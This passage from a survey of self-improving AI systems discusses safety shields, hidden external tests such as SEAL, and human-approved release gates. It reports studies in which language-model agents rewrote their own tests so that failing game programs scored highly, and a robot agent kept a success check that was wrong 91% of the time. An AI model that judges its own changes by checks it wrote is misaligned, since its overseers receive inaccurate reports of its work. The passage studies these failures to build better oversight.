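where *θ*ₘᵢₙ is a proved lower bound on *θ* and *φ*ₘₐₓ is a proved upper bound on *φ*. Suppose *B* is 1 metre per second squared, and the train is travelling at 20 metres per second. With bounds of 0.6 and 0.1, it must allow 400 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it needs only 235 metres. The shield can therefore let the train continue at full speed for another 165 metres.

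To estimate *θ*, the machine compares two measurements taken under different commands and divides the difference in acceleration by the difference in command. Sensor noise makes any single estimate unreliable, so the machine combines many estimates and allows for error, which makes the safety guarantee probabilistic. An unproven heuristic can decide which measurements to use and how to allocate the permitted error probability, because the language for writing such rules can express only statistically sound ones.

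Feng and colleagues also require that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Otherwise, the bounds could improve when it was already too late for the train to stop.

The bounds can also vary from place to place. In another example, the track's slope is unknown, but its effect on acceleration can change by at most *k* per metre. If the effect is at most 0.02 at one point and *k* is 0.0001, it is at most 0.04 at a point 200 metres away. The train can therefore use a measurement at one place to get a weaker bound at another.

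This method covers infinitely many models, but they all have the same form. If *θ* suddenly fell because of ice on the rails, the earlier measurements would give a false lower bound. Neither method can discover a missing constraint. A battery reading can disprove the claim that a step uses 1 unit, but no reading would show that the list of constraints should mention people.

### Agents that write their own tests

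In many self-improving systems, the language model that proposes the changes also writes the checks. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both its program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers separately measured how well each program played under conditions hidden from the model, such as a controller that sometimes repeats the previous action.

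All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on their own tests in every game, but its Pong program lost by the maximum margin and its Seaquest program scored no points. Some programs never learned to play, and others learned but lost the ability in a later rewrite while their scores on their own tests stayed high.

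Restricting how the models could change their tests did not solve the problem. One rule allowed them only to make the tests stricter, but a stricter test can still measure the wrong thing. Another required each program to beat a trivial opponent. In the game Breakout, both rules led to worse results than no rule for four of the six models tested.

Guo and colleagues explain this with a limit of the same form as the earlier one on gates with incomplete information. Suppose the probability of anything the agent can observe differs by at most 0.1 between harmless and harmful changes. A gate that relies only on the agent's own evidence must then reject at least 45% of harmless changes or accept at least 45% of harmful ones.

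### A hidden test from outside

The proposed remedy is SEAL, a hidden test that the agent can neither write nor see. SEAL runs the current program *π* and the candidate *π′* on the same hidden games and compares their average scores, *A*(*π*) and *A*(*π′*). It accepts the candidate if

$$A(\pi') \ge A(\pi) - \max(\delta_{\min},\, \rho\,|A(\pi)|)$$

where *δ*ₘᵢₙ and *ρ* set how large a drop it tolerates. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and its tests.

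SEAL beat the unprotected system for all six models on Breakout, but some of those runs also tried different numbers of candidates. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers, the final scores were:

| Model | No gate | Agent's own tests as the gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
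| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The gate in the middle column also restored the old version after a rejection, and it achieved about 80% of SEAL's average improvement. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from rejecting changes and keeping the old program, even when the agent wrote the tests. The hidden test added less.

Keeping the hidden test scores secret from the agents also seems to matter. When the researchers showed agents these scores, final performance fell for five of the six models and stayed the same for the other. But SEAL still tests only a limited sample of games. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the hidden test score from 12.7 to 14.2, while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

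Reusing a hidden test can also make it unreliable. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) notes that this can happen even with a fixed evaluator if a system keeps using the same data to choose changes. It cites a framework called REUSE, which limits this problem and reduced the share of wrongly accepted changes from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments. However, studies of ImageNet and Kaggle have found less of this overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

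None of these tests is a safety proof, and game scores are a poor measure of harm. The results matter to a gate that requires safety proofs because a proposer that wrote its own constraints could make the same mistakes. If it did, every proof would show only that a rewrite preserves the wrong condition.

### The verifier that was wrong 91% of the time

Luo and colleagues cite a robot agent, originally reported in SEAR's simulated experiments, that saved a faulty success test and kept using it. In one part of the SEAR study, agents practised without being told their tasks or whether they had succeeded, so they had to write their own tests. One agent based its test on 16 attempts, only three of which had failed. The object had not moved in any of the three failures, so even a test that only detected movement would have fitted the data.

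This test later reported success on 699 attempts, and 637 of those reports (91%) were wrong. The robot stopped as soon as the test reported success, so in those 637 attempts it didn't try again to grasp the object. The agent also saved the test's result in memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

The run with this test succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up but no test. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated runs often differ widely, and two runs of another model differed by 20.9 percentage points. The faulty test clearly ended hundreds of attempts too early, but three runs are too few to show how much of the difference it caused.

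*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) looked for a more general effect by using stronger and weaker tests to choose changes to a customer-service agent. The weaker tests led to worse changes, but with only 20 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

### How to judge a new test

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a revised verifier can't be judged by its own standard, because accepting more changes doesn't make it better. Milawa solves this problem for proof checkers by comparing each new checker with the first one. Tests of real behaviour have no exact reference like this, so they need outside evidence.

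*Veritas* (2026) describes a system that improves the instructions a language model follows when writing tests. A mechanical check first rejects edits that mention a particular task or benchmark. The system then keeps an edit only if the resulting tests agree better with official verdicts on separate tasks, which happened in only four of 32 rounds. The official verdicts can also be wrong, in which case the system would favor edits whose tests reproduce those errors.

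### Invariants checked only on a model of the system

Soni's release gates require developers to write a feature's acceptance test before the feature itself, so that the test can't be tailored to the feature. Every later release must still pass all the earlier tests. The system may tighten its policy without approval, but a person must approve any change that loosens it.

Soni followed the same system through six more releases. The original safety invariants stayed the same, while the number of tests grew from 122 to 563. Soni also built small models of new parts of the system, such as its memory and its procedure for accepting improvements, and checked them exhaustively. The memory model has 273 reachable states, and the acceptance model has 72 possible inputs. Each invariant again came with at least one deliberately broken model. This kind of test could have caught a fault like the one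 in MedForge-RSI.

These checks prove facts about the models, but the software that runs is much larger. To keep them in agreement, Soni replays records of the software's actions through the model and stops the release if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million artificial records of permitted behaviour and rejected one that Soni had written to bypass the controls. This shows that the model distinguishes those records, but not that the software will produce only permitted ones. Monitors also check the running system, but they can miss actions because they only take samples. Soni acknowledges that these measures reduce the gap between model and code without closing it.

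The acceptance procedure was also tried on a real language model. It adopted a strategy that the system had proposed, which raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. This was a single run on a small model, without an outside evaluation.
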